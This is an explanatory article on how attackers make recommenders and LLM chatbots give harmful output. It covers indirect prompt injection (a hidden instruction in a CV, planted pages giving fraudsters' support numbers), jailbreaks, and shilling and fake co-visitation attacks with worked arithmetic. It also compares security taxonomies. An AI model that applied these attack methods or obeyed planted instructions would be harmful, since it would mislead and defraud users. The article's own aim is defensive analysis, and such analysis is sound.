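# How attacks make recommender systems and chatbots produce harmful responses

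## How do recommender systems and chatbots produce an answer, and where can an outsider reach in?

Harmful response generation is an attack that makes an AI system produce output that injures the person who receives it or someone else. The output might be a scam shop near the top of a list of recommended stores, a false telephone number for a bank's support desk, verbal abuse, or dangerous medical advice. Computer security has long dealt with leaked secrets (confidentiality), tampering (integrity) and systems that stop working (availability), whereas this attack harms the people who read and act on the output.

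A recommender system picks and ranks items for a user, such as products, videos, news stories or people. A chatbot answers in conversation, and today it usually runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to continue and respond to text. Most of these systems depend on material that their operators did not write, including strangers' ratings, sellers' descriptions, reviews and web pages. An attacker can therefore often manipulate a system by supplying this kind of material, without breaking in.

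### From clicks to a ranked list

A recommender starts from a record of what people did. Deldjoo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendation with Generative Models*, divide this record into explicit feedback, such as ratings, and implicit feedback, such as views and clicks. The simplest method, collaborative filtering, finds users whose past choices resemble a given person's and suggests what those users liked. A variant compares items, and treats two films as similar if the same people enjoyed both. Content-based methods compare the descriptions of items instead. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, date the early versions of both approaches to the 1990s.

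Matrix factorization became prominent in the 2000s, helped by the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. The method gives every user and every item a vector, a short list of numbers, and learns those numbers from the record. To score an item for a user, the system multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the results. Suppose a user's vector is (0.9, 0.1). An item with the vector (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and an item with the vector (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the first item ranks higher. Since the mid-2010s, deep neural networks have computed the vectors in more complex ways, but many systems still compare them like this.

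The vectors are meaningless until training gives them content. One common training rule takes an item the user chose and one the user did not, and penalises the model by −log σ(f(chosen) − f(other)), where f is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is about 0.69 when the two scores tie and about 0.05 when the chosen item leads by 3, so training pulls chosen items towards the users who chose them. The penalty is calculated the same way for every recorded choice, whether a shopper or a script made it.

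Finally, the system sorts the candidates by score and shows the k highest, called the "top-k list". Large platforms have too many items to score each one carefully, so they commonly use three stages, which Google's *Recommendation systems overview* describes. On YouTube, a fast first stage cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. A more precise model then scores those and selects about ten. The last stage adjusts the list, for example by removing items the user has disliked or moving newer ones up.

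The social network X, for example, released the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, as the trade publication PPC Land reported, and updated it in May. According to X's documentation (2026), the system turns a user's history and every post into vectors, retrieves the posts that match best, and adds recent posts from accounts the user follows. A transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost, click, block or report each post. The post's final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with positive weights for likes and reposts and negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. The system runs its filter for spam, violence and gore only after it has chosen the top posts. Until then it ranks posts mainly by predicted engagement, so a harmful post can score as well as a harmless one unless people tend to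 block or report it.

Outsiders can reach this pipeline through the behavioural record and the catalogue. They can alter the behavioural record by creating fake users with chosen ratings or clicks to move a recommender's rankings, which is called profile injection or shilling. This is a form of data poisoning, which means adding or changing training data so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. On an open marketplace or video site, almost anyone can also add an item to the catalogue and write its title and description. That text has little direct effect on a recommender that represents each item only by an identification number, but it matters far more if the recommender processes the text.

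### From training text to a reply

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the fullest public account of the chatbot pipeline from an attacker's point of view. It describes each stage from raw text to finished application, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as its example of training.

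Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from a vast amount of internet text, most of it of low quality. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens, which is too much text to select carefully by hand. Developers therefore scrape text from a wide range of sources, so anything an outsider publishes on the web can end up in the training data.

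Pre-training leaves a model with abilities and tendencies that its developer may not want, and fine-tuning is meant to curb them. The model first trains on a small, carefully written set of ideal replies. People then compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the chatbot trains further to produce replies that the second model rates highly. Developers may gather the examples and comparisons from large numbers of people, so these stages can also include outsiders' work.

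Often a different company turns the trained model into a product. When a user types a question, that company's software assembles a single long text, called the context. It usually opens with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on the chatbot's role and manner. The software may add stored memory, which is notes from the user's earlier conversations. It may also use retrieval, which is looking up documents or web pages at answer time and adding them to the context. The rest of the context is the conversation so far and the new question. In an example from NIST, a financial assistant has instructions to be concise, and a user asks for a company's net income in one quarter. The software fetches two documents about the company's results for the model to use in its answer.

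The model then writes its reply token by token. Many operators pass the reply through an output filter, a separate check that blocks forbidden kinds of text. The filter can detect abuse from the words alone, but a false telephone number looks like any other, so the filter would need the correct number to catch it.

### One channel for data and instructions

Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to a design in which data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. The developer's rules, the user's question and the text of a web page all arrive as one sequence of tokens, so a sentence on the page can change what a chatbot does. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user exploits this by hiding instructions in material that the model reads.

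*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. An employer's software uses an LLM to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one applicant has hidden an instruction in their CV to approve it. The applicant has no access to the employer's system, but the model receives the hidden instruction in the same text as the employer's request and may follow it.

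NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. David C considers the comparison dangerous. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so programmers can guarantee that nothing a visitor types will run as a command. An LLM makes no such distinction because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark some passages as data, or train the model to give priority to its proper instructions, but both measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete remedy.

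Planted commands work because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. But planted content, which includes any page, review, post or item description published so that an AI system will pick it up, can do harm without containing a command. For example, a page might give a fraudster's number as a bank's support line. If the retrieval software selects the page and the model repeats the number, the attack has succeeded. Even perfect separation of data from instructions would not have stopped it, because the page contains only a false statement.

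### Recommenders that read, and chatbots that recommend

The two pipelines now overlap. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways to use an LLM in a recommender. In an LLM-enhanced recommender, the language model assists an older design, for instance by turning product descriptions into vectors. In an LLM-based recommender, the language model produces the recommendations. It can do this in conversation or as an agent that keeps a memory of the user and uses search tools.

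Netflix has tested an LLM-based ranker against its production system. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software writes out a member's viewing history as text, with details such as titles, genres and synopses, and feeds it to an LLM. An added component then scores the entire catalogue in one pass, which also prevents the model from recommending films that Netflix does not have. In a large trial with real users, the new ranker achieved statistically significant gains over the old one while using far fewer labelled examples in its final stage of training. Snapchat has put an LLM-based system into production as one source of its short-video recommendations. According to *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026), this model generates short codes that represent the content of the videos a user is likely to want next.

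How much such designs expose users depends on who writes the text. Sellers can add products to Amazon's catalogue, whereas strangers cannot add films to Netflix's. Amazon's shopping assistant, which launched as Rufus and became Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, takes in a good deal of text written by outsiders. Amazon says the assistant's sources include its product catalogue, customer reviews, community questions and answers, and information from across the web. The assistant also remembers details about each customer and can buy an item automatically when its price falls to a level the customer has set. Customers can also put questions to it in Amazon's main search bar, and Amazon shows AI-written overviews above the search results. Amazon counted more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*).

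AI search does the same with the open web. The software retrieves pages, and an LLM writes an answer from them. The user gets a finished answer instead of the list of links to judge that a conventional search engine returns, and may never look at the page a claim came from.

The ways to attack recommenders have changed as the systems have. *VirusCascade* (2026) says researchers first developed attacks on ratings and clicks, then on the wording of item descriptions, reviews and prompts, and most recently on the memory of recommender agents. Citing earlier work, *GuardAgent* (2026) says fake ratings are less effective against LLM-based recommenders, or only partly applicable to them, and concludes that attackers will turn to item text and system prompts. Fake behaviour could still work, though, because some newer rankers still learn from what users do. Netflix's ranker reads text, but its final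 training stage uses records of what members watched and liked. X's ranker has a design taken from a language model, but the company says it learns relevance entirely from users' engagement.

### Four capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative systems by what the attacker can control, and they name four such capabilities. NIST wrote the list for generative models, but it also fits recommenders fairly well, as the third column of the table shows.

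| Capability | In a chatbot | In a recommender | Attack that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of training data | Publishing text that developers will scrape, or contributing fine-tuning examples | Creating fake accounts with chosen ratings or clicks | Data poisoning, including profile injection |
| Query access | Typing messages to the chatbot | Typing requests to a shopping assistant | Direct prompt injection |
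| Control of resources the model reads | Editing a web page or document that the software may retrieve | Writing an item description or a review | Indirect prompt injection |
| Control of the model | Altering a model's parameters, or offering a doctored model for others to build on | The same, where the recommender uses someone else's model | Model poisoning |

In direct prompt injection, the user types text that overrides the developer's instructions. In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with the model itself so that it misbehaves for later users. An attacker who controls a model can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention.

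The four capabilities let an attacker reach different people. An attacker who can only send queries mostly changes the replies they receive themselves. Those replies can still harm a third party, for example if they contain instructions for a crime, but they do not mislead other customers unless the system stores the conversation or learns from it. Poisoned training data, a doctored model and a planted page all affect people who have never dealt with the attacker and who asked an ordinary question. Of these three, the planted page usually requires the least from the attacker, because it needs no access to the training process and can take effect as soon as the software retrieves it.

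## What is harmful response generation, and how does it differ from a breach of confidentiality or integrity?

Harmful response generation is named for its result, unlike most attacks on AI, which are named for their method. An attacker can use data poisoning or prompt injection to steal secrets, disable a service or show a shopper a scam, but only the last is harmful response generation. An event counts if somebody deliberately caused the output and the output harmed a person.

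### An arranged answer, a jailbreak and an honest error

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot an ordinary question, and it tells them to give a small child an adult's dose of a painkiller, which harms the child. An outsider may have caused this by publishing a page with the wrong dose for the chatbot to find. Vassilev and colleagues note that indirect prompt injection often harms the person using the system. An attacker might want the system to spread targeted misinformation, recommend fraudulent products or services, or send people to fake log-in pages.

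In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Someone who wants malware, for example, words a request so that the chatbot ignores its restrictions and writes it. The harm comes later and usually falls on somebody else. In *AI Security Map*, a study from the research arm of the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) observe that this kind of misuse does damage only when the user achieves their aim. It also depends on the system working well. They describe malware writing as exploiting a model's accuracy and availability, because a criminal needs code that runs. By contrast, a fraudster who plants a page needs a false answer that somebody will believe.

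A jailbreak counts as harmful response generation only if it harms someone. For example, a user who gets a chatbot to swear has broken the owner's rules but hasn't harmed anyone.

The chatbot may also have got the dose wrong without being attacked. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws, including plain inaccuracy, out of their taxonomy of attacks. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), from the networking company, also covers harmful output that is "not necessarily the result of adversarial attacks", because it can still injure people.

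Recommenders also cause harm that nobody planned. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and other Pinterest researchers (2025) collect examples from earlier work. Advertising software showed fewer ads for highly paid jobs to women than to men. A recommender built on a language model suggested cheaper restaurants when a user's name was associated with the Black community. The researchers add that some harms arise from well-meant attempts to prevent other harms.

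Notation from Herlihy and colleagues helps explain how a system can work as designed and still hurt people. Let u be the value of an output to the user, which the user can judge. Let û be the designer's estimate of that value, which the software computes from the user's request, guesses about their preferences and any feedback. The designer trains the software to maximise û. A shop that never delivers may attract plenty of clicks, so û is high although u is negative for everyone who orders. Herlihy and colleagues use the notation for accidents, but an attacker can create the same gap on purpose with fake clicks that raise û without changing u.

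A person who receives a wrong answer usually cannot tell whether an attacker caused it, and the harm is the same either way. The cause matters to the developer who has to fix the problem, because an attacker whose page is removed can publish another, while nobody is trying to bring back an accidental error after it has been corrected.

Attackers can also exploit biases that arise by accident. Herlihy and colleagues cite research showing that language models favour items mentioned often in their training text. A dishonest seller who knew this could publish many mentions of a product to make models favour it.

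### What counts as an injury

Kato and colleagues list 36 negative effects that AI can have outside the system. Twelve fall on people or organisations that use the AI, thirteen on those that do not, nine on society and two on the provider. The lists for users and non-users both include physical, psychological and financial harm. The examples below show how a ranked list or a written reply might cause each kind of harm.

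| Harm | In a ranked list | In a written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A counterfeit medicine near the top of a pharmacy site's results | A dangerous dose, or a false assurance that a recalled product is safe |
| Financial | A scam shop among the recommended stores | A fraudster's number in place of a bank's support line |
| Psychological | Videos that encourage self-harm in a teenager's feed | Abuse or threats aimed at the user |
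| Reputational | A defamatory video that reaches many feeds | A false accusation against a named person or business |
| Societal | False election stories in many voters' feeds | The same false claim in answers to everyone who asks |

A ranked list causes harm through which items it includes and how it orders them. Many people take a high position as a recommendation, even though the list contains no explicit claim about the item. An attack can also harm an honest seller by pushing them off the first page. A written reply contains claims and instructions, so it can mislead a reader who never looks at an item or a source.

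Newer recommenders can generate text as well as suggest items. Deldjoo and colleagues describe systems that explain their suggestions and hold persuasive conversations that simulate human opinions. If such a system recommends a scam shop, it may also give users reasons to trust it. Their chapter on societal harms covers disinformation, manipulation and safety violations, as well as problems that can arise without an attacker, such as bias and filter bubbles.

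In Kato and colleagues' scheme, "reputation" means the standing of the company that provides the AI. A retailer whose assistant gives out a fraudster's number would suffer reputational harm in this sense. If a chatbot falsely accuses a person of theft, the harm to that person would have to be classified as psychological or financial harm to a non-user.

Chang and colleagues sort harmful content more finely, into 25 types. Sixteen belong to a group for safety harms and toxicity, which includes scams, financial harm, harassment, hate speech and self-harm. The other groups cover hacking, intellectual property, privacy and "integrity compromise". The last group contains misinformation and unauthorised medical, legal or financial advice. "Integrity" here refers to whether people can trust the information, whereas in computer security it normally refers to a system or its data.

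A list of content types is useful to a company that wants to filter output by subject, but it would not help the filter detect a false support number.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Confidentiality means keeping secrets from people who have no right to them. In an AI system, these secrets include user data, training data and the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues call this "privacy", as is usual in research on attacks against machine learning.

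Availability means the system works when users need it. An attacker can disrupt availability by taking the service offline or making the output useless. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "prompt bloating", in which an attacker adds so many requests to a user's question that the answer becomes too long to use.

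Integrity means broadly that nobody has altered the data, the model or the output to serve an attacker. The precise definitions differ:

- Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, define it by the parts of the system. An attacker must not alter any component or the connections between components.
- Derner and colleagues define it by the exchange between user and model, which should stay accurate, valid and complete. It fails when data can change between sender and recipient without their knowledge.
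- Kato and colleagues require that nobody has tampered with the models and algorithms, and also that the outputs are as expected.
- Vassilev and colleagues define a violation by the system's purpose. The attacker interferes with the system and forces it "to misperform against its intended objectives", so that the output serves the attacker.

These definitions require different evidence. An engineer can often check for altered parts by comparing the running system with a trusted copy. But someone must specify what a system should have done before anyone can decide whether its output was "as expected" or whether it misperformed. Much of the disagreement about harmful output comes from this difference in evidence.

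### Where the schemes place harmful output

Vassilev and colleagues divide harmful output between two of the attacker's goals. They count it as an integrity violation when a planted web page makes a chatbot recommend a fraudulent product. For generative systems they add another goal, misuse enablement, in which a user sets out to get around the limits that the owner has built into the system, for example through system prompts and safety training. The taxonomy does not specify which kinds of misuse matter, because attackers often use the same techniques whatever content they want.

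Japan's AI Safety Institute has no separate heading for misuse. In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) list "safeguard bypass" as a loss of integrity. An attacker can bypass safeguards through prompt injection or by retraining the model so that it stops refusing. The three also criticise overlaps in the NIST scheme. In their view, its entries for indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" describe the same attacks from different angles, and model poisoning has three identification numbers.

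To remedy this, they list eleven attacks by technical method and eleven impacts separately, then link the two lists. This makes it easier to see that one method can have several results. But all eleven impacts describe the state of the system, such as leaked data, a malfunctioning model or wasted computation, and none covers injury to a customer.

Two schemes from 2024 also used only the three traditional properties. Derner and colleagues treat "response tampering", in which an attacker alters the model's reply, as an attack on integrity. They also classify attacks by target (the user, the model or a third party), which lets them distinguish an attack that deceives a user from one in which the user uses the model against somebody else. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, mark the impact of each attack as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. They note that altered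 model weights can lead to misinformation, which they discuss as a problem of integrity.

Kato and colleagues' map separates system failures from harm to people. They place "generation of harmful responses" among the system failures, under integrity, with prompt injection as its cause. They place physical, psychological and financial harm among the effects on people and society. The map links each harm to the system properties whose loss can lead to it. For harm to users, nearly all these links include integrity, although financial harm can also follow from a loss of availability.

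In one example, a prompt injection compromises a model's integrity, so its administrators lose control of what it writes. The attacker then uses the model to produce disinformation. People who have never used the model read the disinformation and make decisions based on it.

Cisco and, later, Banerjee and colleagues give harmful output its own heading. Chang and colleagues list nineteen attacker objectives, one of which is harmful, misleading or inaccurate content. They put indirect prompt injection under a different objective, goal hijacking, although they acknowledge that one technique can serve several objectives. Listing harmful content as an attacker objective is awkward because it can also result from accidental errors, which have no objective.

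Banerjee and colleagues named five properties in 2026: confidentiality, integrity, safety, availability and authorization. Safety means that an attacker cannot make the system generate harmful or incorrect content. Such content includes abusive output, faulty code, and any answer that is wrong or has low confidence. A wrong answer to a quiz question would therefore violate their safety property even if it injured no one.

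Kato and colleagues use "safety" differently, to mean that the system has mechanisms to prevent harm to life, body, property or mind. In their map, safety is one of six further system properties, all of which can fail after a loss of integrity.

Security teams also use two catalogues that do not sort attacks by the security property they violate. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, lists attackers' goals and methods. Its "External Harms" entry covers damage outside the attacked system, such as financial, reputational or societal harm, or harm to users. The 2025 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the international security organisation OWASP, has separate entries for prompt injection and misinformation. The misinformation entry includes falsehoods that a model generates without an attacker.

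Chang and colleagues rate both catalogues as having no coverage of content safety. That seems too harsh, and their own appendix describes OWASP's coverage as "limited". The ATLAS entry identifies who is harmed but does not sort output by subject, so the rating has some basis on that narrower test. Cisco was also comparing other organisations' work with its own, which it rated as having full coverage on all seven points.

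### One false support number in nine schemes

A customer asks a shop's AI assistant how to reach the maker of a faulty blender. The assistant retrieves a page that a fraudster has published and gives the customer the phone number on it. The customer calls, and the person who answers asks for card details to "process the refund". This type of fraud has also reached real customers.

The page might contain a hidden command to give this number, or just the false number. The table below applies each scheme's definitions. Some placements are matters of judgement, especially in the right-hand column.

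| Scheme | Page with a hidden command | Page with only a false number |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity violation through indirect prompt injection | Integrity violation through a poisoned knowledge base |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | Prompt injection leading to system compromise | No close match; model malfunction, under integrity, is nearest |
| Derner and colleagues | Loss of integrity, with the user or the model as target | Loss of integrity, if an inaccurate reply is enough |
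| Kato and colleagues | Harmful response under integrity, then financial harm to a user | Misinformation from poisoned retrieval, then financial harm to a user |
| Chang and colleagues | Goal hijacking and scam content | Corrupted third-party data and scam content |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of integrity | Loss of integrity |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | Loss of integrity and of safety | Loss of integrity and of safety |
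| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection and external harm to a user | Poisoned retrieval and external harm to a user |
| OWASP, 2025 edition | Prompt injection | Misinformation is the nearest entry |

The false number would not naturally count as a loss of availability under any of the schemes, because the assistant answered promptly. It does not fit well as a breach of confidentiality either, because the customer gives away the secret on the telephone and the shop's system leaks nothing.

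A leak of customer records, by contrast, is a breach of confidentiality. If an attacker persuades the same assistant to print other shoppers' names and addresses, the breach happens at that moment, even if the attacker never uses the list. The danger comes from revealing true information that should have stayed secret, whereas the support number is dangerous because it is false.

A harmful response can also breach confidentiality. If an assistant gives a stalker a woman's new address and he uses it to find her, the response has both leaked private information and harmed her. Kato and colleagues link harmful responses to privacy, and Chang and colleagues include personal information among their 25 types of harmful content.

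### Tampering without harm, and harm without tampering

A breach of integrity doesn't always cause harm. Suppose a prankster uses fake accounts to move a free desktop wallpaper above another that is just as good. The ranking has lost integrity because it no longer reflects what real users like, but nobody is worse off in any way that matters. Harm can also occur without a breach. If an assistant that nobody has interfered with invents a support number that happens to belong to a fraudster, the customer loses money just as before.

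| | Somebody gets hurt | Nobody gets hurt |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody tampered** | A planted page leads the assistant to give a fraudster's number | Fake accounts lift one free wallpaper above another |
| **Nobody tampered** | The assistant invents a number that belongs to a fraudster | The assistant gives the correct number |

Harmful response generation mostly belongs in the top-left cell. A security team that looks only for tampering will treat the wallpaper and the planted support number as the same kind of event, although only the support number needs urgent attention. If the team looks only at harm, it will not distinguish the planted number from the invented one, and may miss an attacker who is preparing another page.

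Jailbreaks are hard to place in the table. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get working malware may not have changed the model, its data or its instructions. Whether they have "tampered" depends on whether a carefully worded request counts as interference. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify the result under integrity, whereas Vassilev and colleagues put it under their separate heading for misuse.

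### Part of integrity, a consequence of it, or a separate property?

It is simpler to treat harmful output as part of integrity. If a fraudster takes over a shop's customer assistant and uses it for his own ends, the assistant is misperforming in the sense Vassilev and colleagues intend, even if the customer hangs up before losing any money. Security staff can then respond to the attack without waiting for a victim, and they don't have to judge every piece of content, which is hard to do consistently.

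This view depends on a clear idea of what the system is for. Herlihy and colleagues distinguish u, the real value to the customer, from û, the estimated value. Operators may intend a recommender to provide u, but their software can act only on û. If the objective is to maximise û, a scam shop with many genuine clicks may rank highly without any misperformance, but the same ranking is a failure if the objective is to provide u.

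Kato and colleagues' map gives the best reason for treating injury as a consequence. Recording the failure and the injury separately lets an investigator show that one failure led to several injuries, or that one injury had several causes. It also lets the investigator record harm from a system that has not failed. Many of the harms Kato and colleagues list can come from misuse of a system that is accurate, available and intact, and a scheme limited to failures would miss them.

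However, the map shows only that a connection exists. Kato and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet measure how severe each effect is, so a minor inconvenience and a serious injury can look alike.

The argument for a separate property is based on the table of tampering and harm. If either can occur without the other, a test for one cannot replace a test for the other. An engineer can confirm that the model's files are unchanged without learning whether its medical advice is good. Somebody has to read and judge the answers to find that out, and a separate heading makes that work harder to overlook.

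Banerjee and colleagues' 2026 definition of safety covers every incorrect output, which is so broad that a security team could become responsible for ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. Limiting the definition to outputs that cause injury would help, although people would still disagree about what counts as an injury.

Fake reviews are a hard case for all three views. Suppose twenty people open ordinary accounts on a shopping site, and each praises an electric heater that has a dangerous wiring fault. Anyone can post on the site, so they bypass no password or access control, although they may well break its rules on honest reviews. They do not alter the software or anyone else's data. When a customer asks whether the heater is safe, the assistant accurately reports that reviewers say it is.

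A definition of integrity based only on whether parts were altered does not easily cover this case, because the form exists for adding reviews. Banerjee and colleagues avoid the gap by including the insertion of malicious data among integrity breaches. But an honest, overenthusiastic buyer could have written the same words, so whether the data is malicious depends on what the reviewer knew and intended, and the review itself may contain no sign of either.

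The definition based on purpose handles this case better. The assistant has done its job correctly if that job is to summarise reviews, but the reviewers have made it fail if its job is to help people choose safe products. Most shops would presumably describe the job the second way, so fake reviews can count as a breach of integrity. However, this conclusion depends on judging whether the answer was good for the customer, which is close to assessing safety directly as a separate property.

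The heater case also fits Kato and colleagues' map, which lists poisoned retrieval as a cause of misinformation and includes physical harm to users and to other people, such as a child in the same house. An investigator could record all of this before deciding whether the reviewers had tampered with anything.

The problem is easiest to detect when safety is treated as a separate property, because the answer is dangerous whoever wrote the reviews. For the same reason, checking safety does not reveal whether the reviews came from twenty deceivers or from twenty honest buyers whose heaters have not yet failed. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as accounts opened on the same day or payments from the seller.

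The dispute is therefore partly about how to define integrity. A broad definition covers nearly every attack in which an outsider arranges a harmful answer, and even a narrow one covers tampering with weights or records. A separate category for harmful responses is most useful when the attacker uses a channel open to everyone and the system works as designed. In those cases, a company may not act on a report that mentions only tampering, particularly if it counts something as a vulnerability only when an access control has been broken. A report that also describes the harm gives the company a reason to act on the reviews.

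## How can fake users and ratings make a recommender promote harmful items?

In profile injection, an attacker picks a target item, opens accounts, and gives each one a history that resembles a real user's. The accounts then all rate the target very high, which researchers call a "push" attack, or very low, which they call a "nuke" attack. The fake ratings take effect when the system next retrains or recalculates which users are alike.

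A fake account's ratings of other items matter as much as its rating of the target, because collaborative filtering gives more weight to users with similar tastes. An account that had rated only the target would resemble no other user, so it would have little effect on recommendations.

### How three fake accounts change a prediction

Suppose a shopping site predicts how a customer, Ana, would rate an electric heater with a dangerous wiring fault. Two real customers with tastes like hers have rated it on a scale from 1 to 5. One has a similarity to Ana of 0.9 and gave it 1. The other has a similarity of 0.8 and gave it 2. The site averages their ratings, weighted by similarity:

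(0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.8) = 2.5 / 1.7 ≈ 1.47

With that score the heater stays off Ana's list. The attacker now adds three accounts with a similarity to Ana of 0.95, and each gives the heater 5:

(2.5 + 3 × 0.95 × 5) / (1.7 + 3 × 0.95) = 16.75 / 4.55 ≈ 3.68

The two real warnings carry only 37% of the weight. Two more fake accounts would lift the prediction above 4. If ten times as many real customers had left the same warnings, the attacker would need 46 fake accounts to raise the prediction that far, so a new or obscure listing is much easier to promote than a well-known one. Many systems also use only a user's nearest neighbours. If this site used the three most similar users, the fake accounts would displace both real customers and the prediction would be 5.

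A nuke attack uses the same arithmetic. If the two real customers had rated a safe heater 5 and 4, its predicted rating would be 4.53, and three fake ratings of 1 would cut it to 2.32.

Practical systems also correct for generous and harsh raters. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) tested a formula that would start from Ana's average rating and add the weighted average of how far each neighbour's rating is above or below that neighbour's own average. If everyone's average is 3.5, the result is still 3.68. But if the fake accounts rate everything highly and average 4.5, their 5 for the heater is only half a point above their average, and the prediction falls to about 3.05. An attacker therefore has good reason to give other items ordinary ratings.

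### The early shilling experiments

O'Mahony and colleagues had already shown that injected users could raise or lower predictions in this kind of system. Lam and Riedl tested whether these changes affected the part of the recommendation list that people look at. They used almost a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran. They chose 22 target films, from obscure titles to long-standing favourites, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. The cruder fake users rated the other films at random around the site's overall average of 3.6. The better ones, called AverageBots, rated each film close to its own average, which many sites publish.

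When 100 AverageBots promoted the target films, the films' predicted ratings rose by 1.3 points on average. The average number of target films in a user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11.5. Lam and Riedl counted the top 40 because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. None of their attacks raised the system's average error across all films by more than 0.023 points, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy would probably have missed them.

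Comparing items instead of users gave some protection. The same 100 AverageBots raised predictions by 0.47 points in an item-based recommender, and the average number of target films in a top-40 list rose from 0.24 to about 0.5. One crude nuke attack made the films appear more often instead of less often.

*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) explained that an attacker can write the whole history of a fake user but can only add to an item's existing ratings. To get around this limit, it suggested a "consistency attack", in which each fake user gives the target item the same rating as the victim's favourite items and gives other items varying ratings. The target's ratings then come to match those of the favourites. In a small invented example, this raised the similarity between the target book and the victim's favourite from −0.78 to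 0.77.

They also described a "segmented attack", in which a seller tries to get one product recommended above its rivals to shoppers interested in that kind of product. If the product is dangerous, a successful attack promotes it to the shoppers most likely to buy it.

### Fake visits on live services

*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) provides the strongest evidence that such attacks work outside a research dataset. The attacks targeted features such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which depend on how often the same person visits two items. In YouTube's published version, the similarity of two videos was the number of shared visits divided by the product of their total views.

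That formula favours obscure items. Suppose a video has 50,000 views, 500 of them from people who also watched a popular cookery video. Its score for appearing beside the cookery video is proportional to 500 / 50,000, or 0.01. If an attacker's video has 100 views and gains 50 more from fake visits that include both videos, its score becomes proportional to 50 / 150, or 0.33. YouTube excluded videos below a minimum number of views, but an attacker could add views to reach it.

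Yang and colleagues ran their attack from one computer for three weeks, after about a week of preparation. Their software opened pairs of pages at irregular intervals through a commercial service that disguised its location and cost about $10 a month. On YouTube, it made roughly 2,400 fake shared visits every 12 hours. By the end, 20 promoted videos appeared beside an average of more than 200 other videos each. For each promoted video, those other videos had over 600,000 past views combined, although this figure measures their popularity, not how many people saw the promoted video.

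The attack also worked on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, on a smaller scale. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 20 other restaurants. eBay gave far more weight to visits from registered users, so the researchers opened ten fake accounts there. A smaller share of their attempts succeeded on eBay than on YouTube, partly because eBay did not show items' view counts, so the researchers had to estimate them.

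These results apply to the services as they were in 2017. Real users could see the altered recommendations, so the researchers chose their targets at random from ordinary listings, kept the tests small and told the companies about the weakness. The later experiments described below used stored data or simulations.

### Choosing the fake data by optimisation

The early attackers followed fixed recipes for their fake histories. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a software library for comparing attacks and defences, calls these heuristic attacks and distinguishes them from gradient and neural attacks, which calculate the fake data. Gradient attacks work out which small changes to the fake histories would promote the target item most. Neural attacks train a network to write histories that look like real behaviour. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang,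 Mu and colleagues, 2021) extended poisoning to recommenders built on deep neural networks. By 2024, *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues) could review more than 30 attacks.

Two further surveys from 2024, *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* by Wang, Gao and colleagues and *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* by Wang, Yu and colleagues, state the attacker's problem as an optimisation on two levels. For a push attack, it comes to this:

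Choose F to maximise HR(t; θ\*), using at most B fake accounts

where θ\* = the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ F)

D is the real data, F is the fake data and t is the target item. L is the error that training is meant to reduce, and θ\* is the set of numbers the model learns from the real and fake data together. HR is the hit ratio, the share of users whose top-k recommendations contain the target. The second line describes the operator, who trains the best model they can from the available data. The first line describes the attacker, who anticipates that training and picks fake data that will make the trained model recommend the target to more users.

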